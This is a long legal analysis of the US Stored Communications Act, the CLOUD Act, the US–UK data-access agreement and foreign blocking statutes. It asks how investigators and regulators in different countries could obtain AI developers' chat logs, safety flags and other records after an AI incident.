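The Department insists that none of this expanded American investigators' powers or lowered the standard for a warrant. The Budapest Convention already requires its members to be able to order people in their territory to produce data in their possession or control, with no exception for data abroad. The Department also lists 16 countries, including France and Ireland, that claim a similar power over data stored elsewhere.

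### The same law keeps content from foreign governments

Section 2713 helps American investigators reach data abroad, but § 2702 of the SCA stops foreign investigators from getting content directly from American providers. It bars companies that offer communications or data storage to the public from giving the contents of users' communications to anyone unless an exception applies (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, 2018).

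A few of the exceptions could matter after an AI incident. The user can consent, which may be the quickest solution if the user is the victim. A provider can obey a US warrant, including one that a judge issued to fulfill a treaty request, or a foreign order under a CLOUD Act executive agreement. Another exception applies to emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, but it covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the SCA defines as an American authority, so foreign police cannot be sure that it covers them.

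Non-content data is easier to get. The SCA restricts providers from giving customer records to American governments but not to foreign ones. A provider may therefore give foreign police an account holder's name or network addresses, though US law does not require it to.

The Congressional Research Service says the law acts as a "blocking statute", meaning that it forbids a company to hand certain data to a foreign authority. Other countries also have blocking laws, and some cover requests from regulators as well as prosecutors.

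| Law | What it restricts | Main route it leaves open | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Content that covered providers hold | A US warrant, an executive agreement or the user's consent | Lawsuits by the users affected |
| Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data that a foreign court or administrative authority demands | A treaty or similar agreement, or another GDPR ground for transfer | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
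| French blocking statute of 1968 | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings | A treaty or other international agreement | Up to six months in prison; fines up to €18,000 for a person and €90,000 for a company |
| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law | Data stored in mainland China that foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies want | Approval by the Chinese authorities | Up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and possible loss of licenses |

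The GDPR covers logged conversations that can be tied to a person, but not ordinary evaluation results. The French statute could cover evaluation results and change records, because they are technical information. The Chinese provision covers all three kinds of log if the developer stores them in mainland China.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order has no effect unless it is based on an international agreement, but the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data still apply. One of these is an important public interest recognized by EU law or a member state's law. The European Commission told the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that the GDPR makes treaties the preferred route, which suggests they are not the only one.

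### How an American court handles a conflict

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating foreign law. The provider can do this only if the foreign country has an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights in its own courts. While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but usually need not produce it.

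The judge then applies comity, the practice by which a court weighs another state's laws and interests before enforcing an order that conflicts with them. The Act tells the judge to consider:

- the American interest in the investigation, and how important the data is to it
- the foreign government's interest in preventing disclosure
- the penalties the provider or its employees might face
- where the customer lives, and his ties to the United States
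- the provider's own presence in the United States
- whether investigators could get the data in time by a less harmful route

If the United States seeks the data for a foreign authority, the judge also weighs that authority's investigative interests. The judge can cancel or change the order only if disclosure would violate the foreign law, the interests of justice favor doing so, and the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident.

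For every other country, judges use an older common-law test. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), which arose from the 1980 crash in Iowa of a light aircraft made by two French state-owned companies. The people who sued the companies asked for documents, and the companies answered that the French blocking statute made it a crime to hand them over. The Supreme Court held that such a statute does not take away an American court's power to order production. It pointed judges to factors such as how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information came from, what other ways there are to get it, and how much each country's interests would be harmed.

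That test gives a company little protection. The Congressional Research Service writes that foreign law generally excuses a company only if it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and would still probably face severe sanctions abroad. The French fines in the table are unlikely to count as severe, although the GDPR's might.

### A company caught between two laws

Suppose a man in Lyon uses email to defraud pensioners in Ohio. His provider is American and stores his emails near Paris. An FBI agent shows probable cause, and a US judge issues a warrant. Section 2713, which the CLOUD Act added to US law, requires the company to produce the emails, but under Article 48 of the GDPR the warrant alone gives it no lawful basis to send them.

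As long as France has no executive agreement with the United States, the company cannot file the motion that the CLOUD Act created. It can instead ask the FBI to use the treaty with France, which the Department of Justice lists as an option in such cases, along with narrowing the request or negotiating. If the government refuses because a treaty request would take months, the judge has to weigh the two countries' interests.

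The American interest is strong, because the victims are in Ohio and the warrant names a single account. But the suspect lives in France, and the treaty offers another route, though a slow one. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, the maximum GDPR fine would be $4 billion. But a European regulator would first have to decide to punish the company for obeying a criminal warrant, and would have wide discretion over the amount. A contempt finding for defying the American judge would be much more certain than a European fine. The judge would probably order production, and the company would probably obey and accept the risk in Europe.

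Suppose the victims are in Lyon and a French investigating judge wants the same emails. French law allows the judge to demand data the company controls, but § 2702 forbids the company to disclose the content. In 2019 the Department of Justice wrote that many American providers refused such orders for fear of liability at home, and that a conflict was possible even when the crime and everyone involved were outside the United States. The company would probably refuse and tell the French judge to use the treaty. That route requires a warrant from an American judge, even though the suspect, the victims and the emails are all in France.

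The company follows American law in both cases. Its headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States, so an American court can penalize it more heavily than a French one can.

### The cable of November 2026

This imbalance is now the subject of a diplomatic dispute. On November 23, 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and to raise it with foreign governments by December 19. The State Department has not published the cable, so public accounts rely on Reuters, which reviewed a copy. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), diplomats were to argue that American law provides for Justice Department oversight and judicial review, and that many other countries have similar rules. They were also to reject comparisons with China, whose laws, according to the cable, compel companies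 to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal.

Rubio objected in particular to SecNumCloud, a French security certification for cloud services, and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. SecNumCloud includes legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU, according to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). The 2022 version of its rules requires providers to have their headquarters in the EU and limits non-EU owners to 24% each and 39% together. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, and EU governments aim to adopt it in late 2027. It would set EU-wide criteria for sovereign cloud services and help public authorities depend less on foreign providers.

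The ownership limits show that European governments have understood § 2713 well. Keeping French data in France would not protect it from American authorities if an American company controlled the servers, so the French rules restrict who controls the provider. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee American authorities would never get data without French approval.

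The American case is strongest on practical grounds. Large providers constantly move data and split it between countries, and the Department of Justice points out that investigators, and sometimes the companies, may not know where it is. A rule based on location could require a separate treaty request to every country with a data center. It would also let companies or their users choose which police could reach them. The comparison with China is incomplete if it ignores the American requirement that a judge approve a warrant for content.

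But judicial approval does not fully answer the sovereignty objection, because the judge is foreign. A French hospital can object that an American judge, applying American law, may decide whether its correspondence leaves France. The fact that other countries have similar rules is also less reassuring than it sounds, because American companies hold most of the world's electronic communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same rule therefore gives the United States access to far more data than it gives France or Ireland. The SCA also prevents France from using its own version of the rule to get content from those companies.

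Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, accuses the United States of claiming access to data everywhere while using trade policy against countries that try to move their data out of reach. He notes that the 2026 US report on foreign trade barriers lists restrictions in more than 30 countries without mentioning the CLOUD Act as a reason for them. The report groups Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud with China's ban on foreign cloud providers.

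Rubio's cable lends some support to this reading, since it warns about rules and public tenders that could shut American companies out of growing markets. It was at least his fourth such directive in a year. Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026) reported in July that an earlier one asked diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, after the White House briefly kept foreigners from the most advanced American AI models. Some European rules may well protect local companies too. But whatever its trade policy, a government that depends on American AI has reason to ask who controls the logs.

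### What the control rule offers a foreign regulator

A regulator in Canada or South Korea could have its own version of § 2713, requiring anyone who sells an AI service there to produce the logs it controls, wherever they are. The United States could hardly object to the principle. But the rule worked against Microsoft because an American court could hold Microsoft in contempt. Neither the CLOUD Act nor its executive agreements require an American company to obey a foreign order. The agreements only remove American legal barriers to complying with qualifying orders in serious criminal cases, and the Department of Justice says they do not cover civil or administrative inquiries.

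A developer's local office may not help a regulator much. If an American developer has a sales team in Toronto, a Canadian regulator can easily serve an order there, but the team may have no access to safety flags or review notes in San Francisco. The regulator would need a law that makes the local office responsible for producing the parent company's records, or some other leverage over the parent.

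Requiring the developer to store its logs in Canada has the same weakness. If staff in California hold the only decryption keys, Canadian officers who seize the servers might be unable to read the logs. American investigators could meanwhile order the developer to produce the logs from California. A Canadian customer that keeps its own logs is more useful to Canadian investigators than a server in Canada.

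An American developer usually cannot cite § 2702 to justify withholding its change records and evaluation results, because they are not users' communications. The regulator still needs a way to impose consequences if the developer refuses to hand them over.

The positions change if the developer is not American. A Canadian regulator seeking conversations from a French developer would face Article 48 of the GDPR, which expressly covers orders from administrative authorities, and the French blocking statute might apply to the technical records. A Chinese developer that kept its logs in mainland China would probably need the Chinese government's approval before giving them to any foreign regulator, including an American one.

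## The US–UK agreement: orders sent straight to the company

Since October 3, 2022, British investigators have been able to send an order for a user's messages directly to an American company. The United Kingdom has an executive agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, and US law no longer forbids the company to comply with orders that meet the agreement's terms.

### The conditions in American law

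Section 2523 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the conditions for such an agreement. The US Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify to Congress that the partner country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. The factors include whether the country has adequate cybercrime laws, respects rights such as fair trial and free expression, and supervises the agencies that will request data. No court can review the certification. Congress has 180 days to block an agreement, but *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* points out that blocking one requires a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or a veto override. A president is unlikely to sign a resolution against an agreement his own government negotiated.

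The section also restricts each order the partner sends:

- The purpose must be to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute serious crime.
- The order must identify a specific person, account, address, device or other identifier.
- It must rest on a reasonable justification based on "articulable and credible facts".
- A court or other independent authority must review or oversee it, either before enforcement or during enforcement proceedings.
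- It may not intentionally target a US citizen, a permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States or anyone located there. Investigators may not get around this by targeting a foreigner in order to learn about an American.
- Investigators may not use it to infringe freedom of speech.

Attorney General William Barr and Home Secretary Priti Patel signed the US–UK agreement in October 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019) defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison.

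Because the agreement bans targeting American companies, British police investigating an AI incident can serve an order on OpenAI or Anthropic for a user's data, but not one that targets the company itself. If they suspect the developer of a crime, they must use the mutual legal assistance treaty instead.

The agreement also has a five-year term, which ends in October 2027 unless the two governments extend it in writing. Either can end it sooner with one month's notice. Separately, the Attorney General must review the certification every five years and report to Congress on any problems. The Justice Department renewed the UK's certification in late 2024.

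### The path of a British order

Suppose a man in London uses an American company's AI agent to empty pensioners' bank accounts, and the Metropolitan Police use bank records to trace him to his account on the AI service. Fraud carries up to ten years in prison in England, so the crime is serious enough to qualify under the agreement. If the agreement covers the AI developer, detectives can apply for the agent's logs under the *Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019*.

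| Office | What it does |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Applies for an overseas production order, naming the agreement and describing the data |
| Crown Court judge | Decides whether to make the order and sets the deadline, normally seven days after the company receives it |
| Investigatory Powers Unit, Home Office | Checks the order against the agreement, certifies that it is lawful and sends it to the company within three months |
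| The AI company | Sends the data to the Unit, or objects |
| Investigatory Powers Unit | Passes the data to the police |

The judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an indictable offense (one that a jury can try) and that the police are investigating it or a prosecution has begun. The judge must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the company controls the data, that the data is likely to be relevant evidence of substantial value, and that producing it is in the public interest.

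No American office appears in the table. The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) named its Office of International Affairs as the Investigatory Powers Unit's counterpart, but the Office does not review British orders in advance and need not know about them.

While they prepare the application, the police can also stop the logs from being deleted by sending a preservation request straight to the company. Article 10 of the agreement allows this for any crime, serious or not. The British government has said it will follow the US legal limit on preservation, about six months in total. Logs that the company deletes after 30 days would survive if the police sent the request within that time. It is less clear what the police could do if the company ignored the request, since the agreement leaves its legal force to British law, and the British side letter cites only "the relevant common law". Article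 10 also lets the police ask the company directly for subscriber information, such as names, payment details and session times.

Overseas production orders under the 2019 Act cannot cover legally privileged material or, except in most terrorism cases, confidential records about a person's health or counseling. People tell chatbots about depression and thoughts of suicide. If a British court decided that the developer owed such a user a duty of confidence, the police could not use an order to get those conversations.

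### What the order compels, and how a company objects

The duty to produce the logs comes entirely from British law. Under the 2019 Act, the order applies wherever the company stores the data. It has the same effect as any other Crown Court order, so the court could punish a company with staff or money in Britain for disobeying it. If the company has neither, the agreement gives the police no way to enforce the order in California.

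A company that thinks the agreement doesn't apply, perhaps because the user turns out to be American, should first object to the British Investigatory Powers Unit, which must respond. If they cannot settle the matter, the company can take it to the American Office of International Affairs. The two offices may confer, but the American office makes the final decision. If it decides that the agreement does not cover the order, the Stored Communications Act again bars the company from handing over content. The company can separately ask a British judge to change or cancel the order, and would be wise to do so quickly because the agreement does not pause the seven-day deadline while the offices talk.

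The Office of International Affairs, which refused to help the French with X, has a different role under the agreement. A foreign request under the treaty cannot proceed until the Office acts, whereas a British order under the agreement goes ahead unless the Office stops it. This is a large practical advantage for the British, but a hostile American government could take it away. If consultations fail, either government can declare that the agreement no longer covers a whole category of orders, and neither can take the dispute to a court. The United States could in principle exclude all orders to AI developers.

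Two further limits apply after the police have the data. British prosecutors need American permission to use it as evidence if doing so raises free speech concerns for the United States, just as American prosecutors need British permission to use data from Britain in a death penalty case. A British prosecution over something a user had a chatbot write might therefore need the approval of the Office that wrote the April letter about X. The British also need American consent to pass the data to a third country. If the same AI agent had stolen from people in London and Lyon, the Metropolitan Police could not forward the logs to France without that consent.

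### Who has used it, and for what

The agreement has mainly been used for surveillance so far. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) gives figures from the Justice Department's first report to Congress, which covers roughly the first two years.

| | British requests to US companies | American requests to UK companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total by October 2024 | 20,142 | 63 |
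| Kinds | 20,105 under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly wiretaps; 37 overseas production orders | 62 for stored data; 1 other |

The British total had already passed 10,000 by December 2023, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). The British government said that in the first half of 2024 the agreement contributed to 368 arrests, the seizure of 94 firearms and the identification of 41 threats to life. Salgado notes that the report does not show what share of the requests produced anything useful.

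For an AI incident, the 37 production orders are the closest precedent, because an investigator usually wants a conversation that has already taken place. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) names only three bodies that obtained data with such orders in 2024: the National Crime Agency, the Metropolitan Police, and the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism command. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees British surveillance powers, called this a developing capability and expected the number of orders to rise in 2025/26.

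Surveillance warrants can produce old messages as well as future ones. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) found that some American companies responded to them with content going back several years, whereas an ordinary wiretap collects up to six months of future messages. IPCO told MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, that MI5 staff were paying too little attention to whether collecting the older content was proportionate. It then required every agency to state what period its requests for stored data covered. A regulator cannot use these warrants because British law reserves them for intelligence, police, tax and defense bodies.

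Congress also hoped the agreement would reduce the number of treaty requests, but Salgado reports that the British kept sending them at the same rate. Because a treaty request cannot be used for a wiretap, he concludes that the agreement replaced at most 37 of them. The real number may be higher, because the surveillance warrants brought in so much stored content.

Neither Salgado's account nor IPCO's section on the agreement gives response times. The seven-day period in the 2019 Act is a deadline and does not include the time to apply to the judge or get the order certified. Still, an order does not have to wait in the Justice Department's queue.

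The imbalance between 20,142 British orders and 63 American ones is mostly due to where the companies are. Few British providers have customers around the world, and most are phone companies, which hold less of what investigators want than an email or cloud service. American investigators are also barred from targeting people located in Britain, who make up most of those companies' customers. Some British providers were reluctant to comply with valid American orders because they feared liability under data protection law.

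The agreement protects Americans more broadly than it protects Britons. British orders cannot target an American citizen even if that person lives in Spain, but a British citizen living there has no such protection from American orders.

### Whether a regulator can apply

A regulator can apply for an overseas production order only if it is listed in the 2019 Act or in regulations made under it. The Act lists police officers, tax officers, the Serious Fraud Office and certain financial investigators. It also lists investigators whom the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, appoints under specified powers. The Home Secretary can add others by regulation, so a British AI regulator could be added without a new Act.

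The FCA's investigators still have to be investigating a crime, and the crime must meet two tests of seriousness. The judge requires only an indictable offense, but the Home Office may serve the order only if it complies with the agreement, which requires an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

For example, if someone uses an AI investment assistant to make deliberately misleading statements to investors, the maximum sentence is ten years and the FCA can use the agreement. If someone uses it to sell regulated financial services without authorization, the maximum is two years, so although a judge could make the order, the Home Office could not send it. If the assistant only breaks an FCA conduct rule, there is no crime and the application fails at the start.

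Breaches of Britain's main workplace safety law carry at most two years in prison, which is too short for them to count as serious crimes under the agreement. Corporate manslaughter, the offense Parliament created for companies whose gross failures kill people, does not count either, because it is punishable only by a fine and other orders against the company. Gross negligence manslaughter by an individual does count, because the maximum sentence is life. The police would therefore have to suspect an individual, such as a hospital manager who ignored warnings about an AI system, before they could use the agreement to investigate a death.

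Australia's scheme is somewhat more open to regulators. Its interception law treats the Australian Securities and Investments Commission and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission as criminal law-enforcement agencies, which may apply for international production orders for stored communications. Their orders too must relate to a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so neither regulator could use the scheme for a purely civil case.

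An investigation that starts without a suspected crime cannot get an order under the agreement. If an AI agent working for a British electricity company disconnected half a city and nobody knew why, engineers might suspect a fault in the model. But no judge could issue an order, because there would be no reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed an offense.

Even if the police suspected sabotage, the agreement would give them only part of what the engineers need. The electricity company can already hand over its own logs or let the developer release them. The engineers would also want to know whether the agent had made the same mistake for other customers that week, to tell whether the cause was a faulty model or a bad instruction. An order must target specific accounts, so the police could not use one to demand every session in which the agent sent a similar command. Nor could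 an order target affected customers in the United States.

A regulator might instead get logs from police who have obtained them under the agreement. British law would govern most of that sharing, but the agreement requires the British to limit how they keep and share information about US persons, including companies incorporated in the United States. They may have to delete or seal such information if it is not relevant to a serious crime or to a threat of death or serious injury. For example, police investigating a fraud might find a log showing that an American developer had ignored a safety flag. If that had nothing to do with the fraud, they might be unable to tell the regulator.

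### The dispute over Apple's encryption

The worst strain on the agreement has come from a demand the British government made outside it. In January 2025 Britain issued Apple a technical capability notice, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. Such a notice requires a company to keep the technical ability to comply with later warrants. This one sought access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of Americans.

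Under section 2523, an agreement may not oblige companies to be able to decrypt data. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports the Justice Department's position that a British demand for weaker security fell outside the agreement because it would come under Britain's own Investigatory Powers Act. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren replied that this "splits the finest of hairs". The department's reading fits the words of the statute, since the agreement did not oblige Apple to do anything. But once a British notice had made the backups readable, the agreement would have let Apple hand them over without breaking American law.

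The American government objected, and on August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), a court that hears complaints about British surveillance, cites a Financial Times report that Britain issued a new order in September 2025. Senior British figures told the newspaper that the Americans were no longer pressing them to withdraw it. The Jerusalem Post says the new order covered only Apple's British customers but dates it to July, possibly because Apple began its current legal challenge in July 2026.

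On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's claim that saying so would harm national security. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

This history suggests that the agreement can survive a serious dispute, at least between close allies. The United States could have ended it with a month's notice, but negotiated over the one demand instead. It appears to have objected much less once the demand excluded Americans. But the secrecy of the British system made the dispute harder to manage. According to a letter to the tribunal from two members of Congress, Britain let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not Congress.

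A similar dispute could arise over AI logs. If the notice power covers AI developers, the British government could require OpenAI to keep a way to read conversations even where the customer holds the encryption keys. *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (Salgado, 2025) describes another British power that looks relevant. Since 2024 the Home Secretary has been able to require companies to give notice before making certain changes, which can include changes to how long they keep user data. A developer under such a notice would have to tell the Home Office before moving to zero retention.

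### Privacy objections and the defenders' answer

The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups opposed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because it would let foreign governments get messages from American companies without an American judge's approval. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the US government does not review each order. The justification required for an order is also less demanding than probable cause, at least on its face. The agreement gives users no right to challenge an order or keep the evidence out of court. British agencies may not target Americans, but they can collect what an American wrote to someone they do target.

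Salgado concedes the last point but defends the agreements. He handled government demands for data at Google for 13 years and took part in the industry's work on the law, so he is well informed but not neutral. He argues that the alternative was worse. When treaty requests took too long, some governments arrested or harassed companies' employees, considered forcing companies to store data locally, or looked for weak points in their networks. An agreement gives a government a lawful route to the data, and the United States can make respect for human rights a condition of the agreement.

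The Apple case weakens this argument, as Salgado acknowledges, because Britain got its agreement and made the demand anyway. He wants Congress to make it harder for a country to qualify if it orders companies to weaken their security. He also suggests that foreign governments notify the United States of each order, perhaps giving the United States a short period to object. Senator Ron Wyden's *Global Trust in American Online Services Act* (2025) would also change the conditions in section 2523.

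Some of these reforms would be awkward for AI regulation. Salgado wants the United States to consider whether a country sets minimum periods for keeping data or requires companies to store it locally. A country that made AI developers keep their logs for a year, so that investigators could find out what went wrong, might find it harder to get an agreement for obtaining them. Advance notice would also involve the Office of International Affairs in every order again.

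The privacy objections are strongest against the surveillance warrants, which make up more than 99% of British use of the agreement. The government issues them in secret, and the published totals do not show which crimes they concerned. An overseas production order for one suspect's AI logs is easier to defend, because a judge must approve it and the police must describe what they want.

### Australia, Canada and the European Union

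Australia is the only other country with such an agreement. It signed in 2021, and the agreement took effect in 2024, according to Lawfare. In June 2025 Salgado told Congress that the agreement did not yet seem to be fully operational, and that companies' own reports showed that Australia used it much less than Britain used its own.

Canada and the European Union were still negotiating at that point, and Lawfare describes both sets of talks as lengthy. In a 2024 paper with Matt Perault, a former Meta official, Salgado called the British and Australian agreements relatively easy to reach. The EU is a harder partner because it has many legal systems and its data protection law restricts transfers in response to foreign orders.

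Under the US–UK agreement, a detective in London who knows a suspect's account can ask a judge for an order with a seven-day deadline. Canada does not yet have such an agreement, so a detective in Vancouver with the same evidence must generally send a treaty request to Washington if the company will not, or legally cannot, hand over the conversations.

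## Whether these laws cover AI developers and their logs

The Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986, covers only companies that carry electronic mail for their customers and companies that rent out time on large computers. The CLOUD Act uses the same two categories. Whether American law stops OpenAI from sending a chat log to a detective in Vancouver therefore depends on whether a chatbot company fits either category.

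### Two kinds of provider

An electronic communication service (ECS) gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Email is the standard example. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, as a cloud storage company does. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that chatbots may well be both, because they carry prompts and answers over the internet and then store them as chat history.

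The act protects different data in each category. An ECS provider may not disclose the contents of a message in "electronic storage", which the act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as ECS providers for messages the recipient had not opened and as RCS providers for opened ones. People usually read a chatbot's answer as it appears, so by the same logic nearly every chat log is an opened message, and the RCS rules matter more.

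Those rules, in § 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, cover content that a provider received electronically from a customer or created by computer processing of what it received. A chatbot's answer fits the second description, although Congress did not have chatbots in mind when it wrote the rules in 1986. The provider must also hold the content on the customer's behalf, solely to provide storage or processing, and must not be authorized to access it to provide any other service. A developer that trains its next model on users' chats may not meet these conditions.

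### Whether a conversation with a chatbot is protected

Most specialists who have written on the question think the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that for more than 20 years American courts have treated the data a browser exchanges with a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as content. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, use the law's legislative history to argue that a prompt counts as content even if no second person receives it. Speakers at a 2026 panel, summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of provider the SCA covers.

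The website cases show that a prompt is an electronic communication, but they don't show that the company receiving it is a provider. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that letting customers book flights on its website did not make the airline JetBlue either kind of provider. JetBlue was one party to the exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* likewise notes that the act does not apply when a government seeks records from a party to the communication.

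Whether these laws cover a chatbot developer therefore depends largely on whether it is more like an email company, which carries other people's messages, or an airline, which corresponds with its own customers. A user who asks ChatGPT a question is arguably writing to OpenAI, whose computers write back, so OpenAI is holding its own correspondence. But a user who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary is using OpenAI's computers to process a document, much as he might use an online word processor, rather than corresponding with the company. The objection that the developer is a party to the correspondence therefore seems stronger against calling a chatbot an electronic communication service (ECS) than against calling it a remote computing service (RCS).

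The RCS category raises a separate difficulty because it limits what else the provider may do with the data. This limit came up when Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, sought evidence from Snap and Meta, and the companies cited the SCA. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (July 2024), the California Court of Appeal held that the act did not protect the data because both companies could access and use it for their own business purposes. The case then went to the California Supreme Court, where EFF, a digital rights group, urged the court to reject this reading, arguing that people expect privacy even from companies that can see what they store.

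If the Court of Appeal's reasoning is right, it could apply especially strongly to AI developers. Several of them train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, so two people could type the same words into the same chatbot and only the one who had opted out might have the SCA's protection. That would be an odd result, and the reasoning would also put the protection of ordinary email at risk, since providers scan messages for spam and malware. A state court's view of a federal law does not bind federal judges, but the condition is in the text of § 2702, so they will have to interpret it.

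No reported decision had directly settled the question when Colorado Lawyer published its article in mid-2026. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a federal judge in California found on December 3 that OpenAI had failed to show that the SCA applies to ChatGPT, but she made that finding while deciding whether to keep court documents sealed.

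Other court orders are also hard to interpret. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld an order that OpenAI give copyright plaintiffs 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. The SCA has no exception for civil lawsuits or anonymized content, so the order fits poorly with the view that the SCA protects chats. But OpenAI had itself proposed producing the anonymized sample, and judges generally rule on the objections the parties raise.

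The US government has acted as though the SCA applies. When a Homeland Security agent in Maine sought a ChatGPT user's records, his warrant application cited the SCA. Pfefferkorn reads this as close to a concession, but warns that the agent may have just reused his template for email warrants. The FBI also obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI with a warrant, but it is sealed, so the public doesn't know which law it cited. Using a warrant is weak evidence that the SCA applies, because the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, may require one whether or not the SCA does.

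American investigators also have reason to want a broad reading of the SCA's definitions. Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same definitions shape the CLOUD Act and Section 702, a major foreign surveillance law. A ruling that freed chatbot companies from the SCA's restrictions could therefore put them beyond some of the government's powers too.

### Records other than the chat

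A business customer's API traffic is easier to classify than a consumer's chat. The customer pays the developer to process data, and OpenAI does not train on API data by default, so the arrangement looks much like the remote computing Congress had in mind. The classification is still open to some dispute because the developer scans the traffic for abuse. The SCA allows an RCS provider to disclose content with its subscriber's consent, so a hospital that used the API could let the developer release the hospital's logs.

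Section 2702 applies only to services offered to the public. An API that any business can sign up for qualifies, but a model that a developer shares with a few chosen partners might not. If the developer's own staff were running the agent that caused the incident, there would be no customer for the SCA to protect.

An AI agent's action trace combines material from different sources. Suppose an agent empties a pensioner's bank account after reading a malicious web page. The user's instruction counts as content if a chat does. The developer arguably "created" the agent's reasoning and commands by processing that instruction. The web page came from a stranger rather than the customer, so it fits the RCS rule less well, though a developer would find it hard to separate from the rest of the trace. The bank has its own record of the transfer command, and the SCA would not prevent it from giving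 that record to the police, because the bank received the command as a party.

A safety flag could count as either content or a customer record. A bare score attached to an account looks like a customer record, which the SCA does not prevent a company from giving to a foreign authority. But the federal definition of content includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A flag reading "user describes plan to attack a school" plainly conveys the substance. A flag reading "Violence, high" is harder to classify, and a developer that wanted to refuse could argue that it conveys the meaning too. A regulator could first ask for aggregate counts, such as the number of flags a model raised in March, because they reveal nothing about any one user's messages.

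The Stored Communications Act would not stop a developer from handing over its own staff's correspondence, such as a chat in which safety reviewers argued about whether to call the police, although the developer might have to remove passages quoted from the user's conversation. Model change records are also outside the act because they contain nothing a customer sent. The developer may still object that the staff discussions or change records contain trade secrets or legal advice.

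### How the developers handle requests

While the law is unsettled, access to logs depends heavily on the companies' own policies. Under a policy in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives US authorities content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. The policy is more flexible for foreign authorities. OpenAI may answer a foreign order directly if the order would bind a company in that country and if disclosure is consistent with US law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own terms. Otherwise, the authority must use a treaty, an executive agreement, a letter rogatory or another channel between governments.

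The policy also changes where some requests go. OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT to people living in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, under Irish law. If French police want the chats of a suspect in Lyon, OpenAI will normally direct the police to the Irish authorities rather than the US authorities. The American company holds the records of Canadian users.

Even read in a regulator's favor, the policy covers only data about users and doesn't explain how to request evaluation results or model changes. Each request must also identify the account unambiguously, so a regulator cannot use one to search every account for the same mistake. Orders under the US–UK agreement have the same limit. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI may well be able to search across accounts, because in the Maine case it located an account from a particular prompt and response. She would like AI companies to resist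 such broad searches, and cites Google's experience with geofence warrants, which demand data on everyone who was near a place at a certain time. After Google began complying, these grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States, and it eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

The numbers are still small but growing quickly. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and those for the first half of 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

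| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 received, 146 led to disclosure | 620 received | 20 received, 7 led to disclosure |
| Content | 75 received, 62 led to disclosure | 146 received | 2 received, 2 led to disclosure |
| Emergency | 10 received, 1 led to disclosure | 28 received | None |

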